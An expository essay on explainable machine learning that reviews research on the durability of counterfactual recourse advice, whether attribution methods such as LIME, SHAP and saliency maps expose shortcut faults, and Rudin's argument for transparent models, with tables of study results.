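An applicant may need a year to pay off a debt, and by then the lender may have retrained its model. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this makes advice useless. They trained a model on one dataset, generated counterfactuals for the people it rejected, and trained the same type of model on a second dataset. They then counted how many of the counterfactuals the new model rejected. These are some of the results for the method of Wachter and colleagues:

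| Type of model | Bail decisions, 1978 then 1980 | School grades, Jordan then Kuwait | German credit, original then corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

The results varied widely, and high accuracy did not prevent failure. Both logistic regression models for bail were at least 94% accurate, but the second rejected almost everyone who would have followed advice based on the first. The school results matter less, because the two datasets had fewer than 130 pupils each and lenders do not retrain their models on customers from another country.

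Rawal and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that advice that requires smaller changes is more likely to fail. The nearest counterfactual is usually only just enough to change the decision, so a small change to the model can undo it. If the invented lender lowered its risk limit from 30 to 20, it would again refuse an applicant who had only paid off the debt and had a risk of 25. An applicant who had also cleared the missed payment would have a risk of 20 and get the loan.

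Even retraining on almost the same data can invalidate advice. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites earlier research in which this happened after developers changed only the initial weights or left out a single record. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju address the problem with ROAR, a method that looks for advice that will remain valid under a range of possible changes to the model. They prove that the extra effort required of the applicant has an upper limit, but applicants still have to do more work because the lender might change its model.

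Wachter and colleagues had already suggested a simpler solution. A lender could keep using the old model for applicants who received advice based on it, or promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a fixed period. This protects applicants better than ROAR does, because it works however much the model changes. But the lender bears the cost, since it may have to make some loans that it would refuse under the new model.

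### Does advice help people game the model?

Organisations often worry that people who know what a model rewards will game it, as Lipton's consumers did when they asked for higher credit limits. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that gaming can hurt applicants too. In its example, a company screens candidates for programming jobs with a model that favours people who have a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected candidate could earn a degree, which teaches programming, or use a tool that generates fake GitHub activity every day. If many candidates use the tool, GitHub activity stops indicating skill and the next version of the model gives it no weight, so candidates who followed advice to increase their activity are rejected again.

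König and colleagues simulated this with several invented datasets and one based on college admissions. In the admissions case, they updated the model after people had followed the advice, and those people's acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80%. This happened both with ordinary counterfactuals and with a method like that of Karimi and colleagues. With a third method, which recommends only changes that make the applicant better qualified, the acceptance rate did not change. König and colleagues had deliberately made the signs of ability easier to change than its causes, so the experiment shows that advice can fail badly but doesn't measure how often it does.

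König and colleagues conclude that organisations should recommend only changes that improve an applicant's real qualifications. This deals with gaming better than secrecy does. Somebody who pays off a debt is better able to repay a loan, so the lender loses nothing by recommending it. If a feature is easy to fake, the lender has a reason to rely on it less, although König and colleagues note that dropping such features may make the model less accurate. The rule also requires lenders to know which features causally affect repayment, and it can still fail. In one constructed example, candidates who earn a degree after a rejection are less able on average than earlier graduates, and the updated model rejects everyone with their profile.

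### Experiments with people

Researchers have tested counterfactuals on people much less often than they have invented new methods. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, which found that only 21% of studies included user tests and 7% used them to compare methods.

The best evidence that counterfactual explanations help people concerns understanding. Choudhury and colleagues describe two experiments by Warren and colleagues (2023), with more than 330 participants in total, in which people who saw counterfactuals predicted a system's output more accurately than people who saw causal explanations or none. This supports the first aim of Wachter and colleagues, but people who can predict a system's output may still be unable to change a decision about themselves.

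Results on fairness are less clear. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) randomly divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Four groups saw cases with different styles of explanation, and the fifth saw no explanations. Everyone rated the decisions on five measures related to justice. In a separate experiment, another 65 people compared all four styles for the same person. The style of explanation made a difference mainly when people could compare several styles, which a real applicant usually cannot do with one letter from one lender. Using such ratings as the goal is also a problem, because an explanation that makes an unfair decision seem fair does harm.

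In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 online workers read about 20 rejected loan applications and chose which of two counterfactuals they preferred as advice for each. They chose the one nearer to the original application 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Distance is thus a weak guide to what people want, though nearly every method minimises it. The participants also disagreed about what would be hardest to change, with one naming education and another the credit score.

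In a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues learned each person's preferences from a series of choices. Their model rules out changes that are too large for the person to accept, then weights the rest by how difficult the person finds them. It predicted people's preferred counterfactual 84% of the time. These preferences were about imaginary loans, though, and a person may prefer advice they would never follow.

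Studies reviewed by Budde and colleagues suggest that people find counterfactuals more useful than lists of important features for deciding what to do. But Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) found that counterfactuals poorly matched to a person's needs can be worse than feature-based explanations. Uth and colleagues (2025) found that people were more satisfied when they could state their preferences. Following those preferences did not consistently improve people's reactions, so being asked may matter more to them than the advice that follows.

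There is little real-world evidence on recourse. None of these experiments followed people refused by a real lender to see whether they acted on the advice, got a loan the next time and repaid it. The simulated loan task in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) comes closer. Participants could try to improve their credit level between applications, and the outcomes affected their pay, which had a median of $4.30 for 27 minutes. Researchers could use a similar task to test recourse by giving counterfactuals to half the participants and comparing how many loans each half obtained. A lender could run the same comparison with its own refused applicants.

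## Do attributions describe models well enough to find their faults?

Advocates of explainable AI promised developers that explanations would expose a model's faults before the model did harm. The faults they usually have in mind are shortcuts, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not in real use. Accuracy tests miss shortcuts when the test data come from the same source as the training data, because the shortcuts work there too.

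When attributions highlight something irrelevant, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, a developer can conclude that the model may have a fault. If the attributions all look sensible, the developer may conclude that it has none, but that conclusion needs much stronger evidence. Routine checks before release would depend heavily on it, since most of them will turn up nothing odd.

### Faults that attributions have exposed

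Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, built a bad image classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

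This is encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without an explanation. Nearly half the students had suspected that the model was using the snow before they saw any explanation.

Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence because nobody had planted the fault. A program that sorted online messages into atheism and Christianity correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly always in those about atheism. Its accuracy on web pages about religion was only 57%. A version trained without many of these misleading words was less accurate on the held-back messages (89%) but more accurate on the web pages (69%). A developer who relied on accuracy on the held-back messages would have chosen the worse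 program. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the better one when they saw explanations from both.

The best-known fault in a standard benchmark is in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a tag naming the picture's source, and nobody had noticed until Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on the set. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output back through the model. For some horse pictures, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was.

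To test this suspicion, they cut out the tag, which made the classifier much less confident in the label "horse". When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand language but was reading the questioner's face.

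A more serious case comes from medical imaging. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the approach of several published COVID-19 detectors, taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any difference between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

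Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, and the two collections used different styles of marker. DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when the new marker came from an infected patient and fell when it came from an uninfected one, and they changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

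In this case an accuracy test on outside data had already revealed the problem, and the maps helped to find the cause. But DeGrave and colleagues point out that such tests can't reveal every shortcut, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. Their networks had learned how patients were positioned, for example, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in both sets of data. This is a good reason to examine a model that has passed its accuracy tests. It doesn't justify their further claim that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, because they had not shown that the maps would reliably find a shortcut.

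Attributions can also help with tables of data. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) used Shapley values to show that a model of credit-card default depended mainly on the customer's latest repayment status. A lender could reasonably consider this, so the attributions did not look wrong. The fault appeared only when they plotted the model's errors, which were large for customers who had recently paid on time and then defaulted, or had recently paid late and then recovered.

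### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

A heatmap can help to find a fault in a network only if it depends on what that network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two ways to test this:

- Replace the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and redraw the heatmap each time. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be describing it.
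- Shuffle the labels in the training data, train a second network until it has memorised them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, hardly changed either.

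With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative attributions no longer resembled the original. Someone looking only at which pixels were bright could easily have taken the heatmap for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without using any network, produces pictures very similar to some of these heatmaps. The outline in a heatmap may therefore come from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned.

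*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the first test depend on the images. If a photograph has one prominent object, a trained network and a random one might both respond to it. The researchers combined several objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object each network was trained to name, and gave visibly different results for a random network.

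This is a fair defence of guided backpropagation, but it does not make a convincing heatmap good evidence. Passing the test shows only that a method depends on the weights, and such a method can still describe them wrongly. Researchers sometimes forget this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of image classifier and concluded from the changed maps that the model used the highlighted regions, which doesn't follow.

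The strongest challenge to the horse story is *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so the watermark was no help in telling them apart. The third had no watermarks. The table gives each network's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

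| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network had learned a shortcut, because it did much worse once the watermark stopped indicating a dog. The five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of an average part of the picture in both this network and the second, although the area should have received far more in the first if attributions reveal what a network has learned. The presence of a watermark in a picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in the third network, which was trained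 on pictures without watermarks.

Some of this highlighting may be faithful. Watermarks made the third network less accurate, so they affected its outputs. The second network may have needed to detect the watermark to discount it. But in both cases, a developer looking for shortcuts would still have had a false alarm.

A more serious problem appeared when Clark and colleagues reversed the way the software encoded brightness, so that dark pixels had high numbers, and retrained the networks. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially the same, but in the two networks trained with watermarks, three of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. They did not test LIME or Grad-CAM, which may behave differently. For the methods they did test, a bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence that a network relies on the tag. The evidence against the horse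 classifier remains strong because Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag and pasted it elsewhere.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Snow and source tags are easy to recognise as irrelevant once a heatmap highlights them. But developers often don't know what to look for, and may examine only pictures without the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues created this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class, and compared the resulting networks with normal ones.

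When the pictures contained the tag, heatmaps from defective networks usually highlighted it. Heatmaps from normal networks often did too, although the tag had little effect on those networks' predictions. When the pictures did not contain the tag, the heatmaps did not clearly show that a network was defective. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background, which is not a distinct object that a heatmap can highlight.

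Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, the training pictures that most influenced the prediction, or scores for how much the output depended on named concepts such as stripes. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

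| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, heatmaps made people less confident in the defective model, lowering its rating from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3 would not stop a release. People rejected the model only when they were given both concept scores and a warning, and somebody has to name a concept before software can score it.

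Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than this suggests. They criticised the numerical measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used, and showed that one of these measures gave heatmaps of pure noise a score of 0.965, compared with 1 for perfect heatmaps. They replaced the human judge with a program that learned to tell, from a heatmap, whether a network had a shortcut. On simple pictures of shapes, where guessing would be right half the time, the program was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise across the whole picture.

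The result shows that people can overlook useful information in a heatmap, but it does not solve the developer's problem. For each shortcut, the program had learned from 70 networks that used it and 70 that did not. A developer who could supply such examples would already know which shortcut to look for.

SpRAy, a method by Lapuschkin and colleagues, does not need such examples. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and groups similar heatmaps so that a person can examine each group. In the horse pictures it found four groups, including two in which the classifier used the source tag. It also found a fault in a second model, a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault. People had already inspected this network's heatmaps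 for all 20 classes of object and missed the fault, even though the heatmaps contained the evidence.

### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods may explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), showed practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. One pair gave LIME's and KernelSHAP's scores for the seven features of a defendant in the COMPAS data. In 50% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly disagreed, in another 18% that they completely disagreed, and in only 4% that they completely agreed. The researchers chose which pairs to show, so these figures are not a general rate of disagreement.

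Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. For the invented loan applicant, the most local LIME fit correctly gave low income 30 points, and Shapley values computed against a clean record correctly gave it 20. A developer who doesn't know what each method measures may choose the explanation that looks more reasonable. This would tend to hide faults, since a fault is likely to look unreasonable.

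A single method can also give different answers for equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (they carry nearly the same information), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and district predict default equally well. One round of training may produce a model that relies on income, and the next a model that relies on district. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. A new feature at the top of the ranking after retraining may therefore be an accident of training rather than a sign of a new fault.

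### The impossibility theorem

Developers often want to know what would happen if one feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing. The family includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Its members have two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
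- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose two lenders' models use only an applicant's debt, and both predict a risk of 10% for no debt and 30% for a debt of £20,000. Both models give someone who owes £20,000 an attribution of 20 points relative to a debt-free applicant, because completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference in risk. In the first model, the risk rises steadily by one point per £1,000. In the second, it rises to 40% at £10,000 and then falls steadily to 30% at £20,000. Paying off £1,000 would therefore lower this applicant's risk under the first model and raise it under the second, but the attribution is the same for both.

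The proof turns this into a general rule. For any behaviour near the applicant, and any attribution, someone can construct a model that has both by adjusting what it does far away. Now suppose a developer uses attributions to test for some behaviour. Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. The theorem states that, in the worst case over all the possible models,

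sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1.

The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case, and part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the developer is asking about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave differently near the case than far from it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but weighted sums are not, and most attribution methods describe weighted sums correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover the earlier loan formula, because its features are yes-or-no.

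Real training may rarely produce such awkward models, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem does not rule this out. They therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and a related method did much better on some tabular datasets, probably because they examine the model's behaviour near the input being explained. For images, every method performed close to guessing, but the questions concerned single pixels, which few developers ask about.

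Defenders of SHAP can also say, correctly, that it was never meant to answer this question. In the debt example, 20 points is the correct difference between the applicant and the baseline under both models. The theorem is therefore about a mistake in using attributions, not in calculating them. But people do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival.

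Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. They calculate that, if there is a limit on how abruptly the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for a small effect, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of finding a real effect. For a small model of tabular data, 20,000 runs take very little compute. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might matter in combination, so developers still need a way to choose which ones to test.

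### What developers do with attributions

In their 2019 interviews, Bhatt and colleagues found that feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation in use, and Shapley values the most common form of it. Engineers mainly used attributions to check whether the most important features made sense. Organisations generally judged whether an explanation was correct by comparing it with the views of subject experts, and many tried to bring the two closer together. One research scientist reported that senior staff strongly promoted explainability, though it sometimes became a box to tick.

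Comparing attributions with expert opinion can expose a fault, as the surprising rule about asthma did in the pneumonia study. But the comparison measures how plausible an attribution seems to experts, not how faithfully it describes the model. If a team keeps adjusting its explanations until experts find them reasonable, it may remove the oddities that would have revealed a problem.

Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, observed that data scientists often struggled to see how the methods differ and so ended up using industry standards such as SHAP. In the same year, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misread the output of such tools and trusted it too readily.

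These studies are six or seven years old, and recent work has improved the tools more than it has documented how companies use them. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, published in 2026, presents programs that make SpRAy easier to run and uses them to find the horse tag again. SpRAy suits developers better than looking at a few heatmaps because it covers the whole dataset and highlights unusual groups.

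*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces faults to the training data by linking a prediction to particular regions of particular training pictures. It reports that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attributions had missed. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to recordings so that a model would use them to recognise emotions. The best explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. A model trained on the original recordings also gave some importance to a cough, so a developer would still have to check whether a highlighted cough was a fault. In both studies the researchers knew what they hoped to find, and neither measured how often a working developer would discover an unfamiliar shortcut.

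Hall and colleagues recommend using explanations to understand a model and separate debugging tests to decide whether to trust it. The evidence since 2019 supports this distinction. Computing attributions for a whole dataset before release is an easy way to identify possible faults, and developers can then test each one by altering the relevant feature and running the model again. A release record that lists those alterations and their effects is much more useful than a note that someone reviewed the heatmaps and saw nothing unusual.

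## Would a transparent model make explanation unnecessary?

Developers alter a model's inputs and watch its outputs because they cannot read the model itself. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should not use such models for high-stakes decisions in the first place. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues as follows:

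1. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would equal the model, and the organisation could keep the explanation and throw the model away.
2. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, transparent models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.
3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use transparent models, which supply their own explanations.

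The claim about faithfulness is right for simplified copies of a model, such as TREPAN's trees and LIME's weighted sums. But an explanation can leave things out without being false, as a counterfactual does. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) adds that an incomplete explanation is good enough when it exposes a fault.

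Rudin also objects to opaque models on practical grounds, because people cannot easily combine their output with other information. For example, the COMPAS risk score ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it.

### Models that people can read

The most flexible of the common transparent models is the generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

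score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for a chosen pair of features. When the outcome is yes or no, the score is usually the log odds. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), cycles through the features many times. For each feature, it fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of the result to the model. The feature's curve is the sum of its trees.

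The invented loan formula is a model of this kind, with three one-feature terms and one pair. These are the points it adds for income and debt together:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 0 | 10 |
| Low income | 10 | 40 |

The combination is plainly worse than the sum of its parts. The applicant's Shapley values of 20, 20 and 5 do not show this, because they would be the same under a formula with no interaction, 10 + 20L + 20D + 5M.

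An expert can also edit a curve without retraining the model, for example to remove the asthma pattern found in the pneumonia study. If developers delete the feature and retrain instead, the model may learn the same pattern from related features. But to edit a curve, the expert must notice the problem, and the data may not show what the correct values are.

Rule lists are simpler. Rudin describes one from a program called CORELS that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

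- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ · number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best possible list in under a minute, and the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. This result is embarrassing for a commercial product, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Readers can also easily see that the list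 uses sex as a factor, so a court can object to that, but being able to see it doesn't settle whether the objection is right.

A scoring system adds up whole-number points. An example from another program, RiskSLIM, scores people released from prison on five items, including one point for being 18 to 24, one for having at least two prior arrests, and minus one for being 40 or over. A total of 2 means a 73.1% chance of arrest within three years, and a total of −1 means 11.9%. Doctors have long made scoring systems by hand, but one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build one this way before using RiskSLIM.

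Even with a transparent model, somebody still has to tell a refused applicant why, but they can take the reason straight from the model. Rudin gives the example of a lender whose model is a long list of grounds for refusal, one of which is "at least 4 bad past trades". An applicant who meets that condition needs to be given only that reason, which is true and sufficient however long the list is.

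### How much accuracy do transparent models lose?

Rudin's evidence that transparent models can be as accurate as opaque ones comes partly from applied projects. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and repairing the data brought much larger gains, and the most accurate models were small and readable. In FICO's 2018 credit-scoring contest, entrants had to build an opaque model and explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which matched the accuracy of the opaque ones and won a prize.

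Results vary more in larger comparisons. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using macro F1, a score up to 1 that weights each class of outcome equally. On five of them, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.045 of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. On the other two, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.19.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets. EBMs did best, by a clear margin when predicting quantities but only slightly when predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Developers can use this result to choose which transparent model to try first, but not to estimate how much accuracy they would lose by using one, because the study included no opaque models.

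*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from October 2026 that does allow that comparison. The leaderboard has 99 entries and covers TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. It ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The last column of the table below gives the average reduction in error from switching to the best method for each dataset.

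| Method | Readable? | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | No | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | No | 1,173 | 22.7% |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well when transparent models are compared with the boosted trees that dominated this kind of work for years. The ratings imply that an EBM would beat CatBoost on about three datasets in ten, and the difference in error is modest. But the EBM entry combines several tuned models. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, scored 1,220.

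A model pretrained on many tables makes each prediction by taking in the user's whole training table along with the new case, and it never produces a formula for the user's data that anyone could inspect. TabArena's ratings imply that TabPFN-3.5 would beat an EBM about 97% of the time. This lead is recent, since the pretrained TabPFNv2 still ranked below the best boosted trees in the original *TabArena* (2025) results.

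Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so the last column matters more to a lender. If a lender's EBM had an error of 10, switching to the best method would reduce it to about 8. That might be worth a lot of money on a million loans but very little on a thousand. Rudin could reply that a benchmark with fixed tables leaves out the gains from understanding and repairing the data, but a developer can use a readable model to repair the data and then train an opaque one on the result.

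Pretrained models may also help people build transparent ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained model that takes a table and produces the curves of an additive model in one pass. A lender could then deploy the curves instead of the network.

Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban an opaque model whenever a transparent one performs equally well. Sellers can now get around this ban more easily, because a pretrained model will often perform at least slightly better. The weaker rule would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. This rule takes little effort to follow, and it would show everyone what the organisation gains by using an opaque model.

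### Many good models for the same data

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate transparent models. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that one dataset often supports many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition of the Rashomon set:

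R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Some models in the family under consideration have an error on the training data that exceeds the best model's by no more than somebody is willing to accept. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can read.

In the loan data, for example, the one-test tree that refuses applicants with both a low income and high debt makes the same decisions as the lender's formula, and so does the simpler formula 5 + 20L + 20D + 5M. If the lender needs only decisions and not the risks, it could use the tree and lose nothing.

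*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) turns the argument into a proof. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it. A Rashomon set that contains a whole neighbourhood of complex models must then also contain a simple one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noisy outcomes make the set larger, because noise stops complex models from gaining an advantage over simple ones. This would explain why short rules do so well at predicting arrests, which depend on many things that no database records.

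Crook and colleagues object that Rudin gives no good reason to think that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. The proof addresses part of this objection, but it assumes that simple models can closely approximate complex ones, which is much of what a sceptic doubts. They are also right that proving a simple model exists does not show how to find it. No known method, for instance, finds the best decision tree quickly in every case.

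For a rough answer on a particular dataset, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends training several very different kinds of model. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. If a pretrained model far outperforms the others, the search is less promising. The set also depends on the best model available, so a transparent model that belonged to it in 2018 may no longer belong.

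### Images, sound and text

Transparent models don't help much with photographs, because the features are pixels and a short rule about pixels would mean nothing. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand, and that networks which learned their own features then did much better. People easily recognise a cat but cannot explain how in terms of pixels. Large language models seem to depend on patterns in text that are too numerous and subtle for anyone to list.

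For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers to stored examples, then add up the similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But a user can follow only the final addition. An ordinary deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and the user can't tell whether it compared their shape, colour or lighting.

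### The cost of building transparent models

Rudin accepts that transparent models can take more computing and more expertise. The computing is rarely a serious obstacle for tabular data. Billa and colleagues found that the more flexible transparent methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as simple ones, but they limited training to five minutes for each final model. Skilled analysts cost more, and many organisations don't have them.

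Crook and colleagues therefore add development time to the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They argue that, for some tasks, a team with a fixed amount of time can improve one only by reducing the other, but may improve both if it has more time. They object that Rudin allows plenty of effort for building a transparent model but doesn't consider how well people could explain an opaque one with the same effort. The criticism is fair, though their chart of the trade-off is as hypothetical as DARPA's was.

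### When readable models mislead

A model can be open to inspection and still be hard to understand. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise terms in EBMs and similar models are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pairwise term to a simple bump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairwise terms.

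Correlated features can also mislead a reader. If income and district carry the same information, an additive model may split the effect between two shallow curves, and neither could seem to matter much. Even a clear rule may fit the data without being true of the world. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, warns that they may reflect bias or measurement errors and that nobody should treat them as causal thresholds without expert checks.

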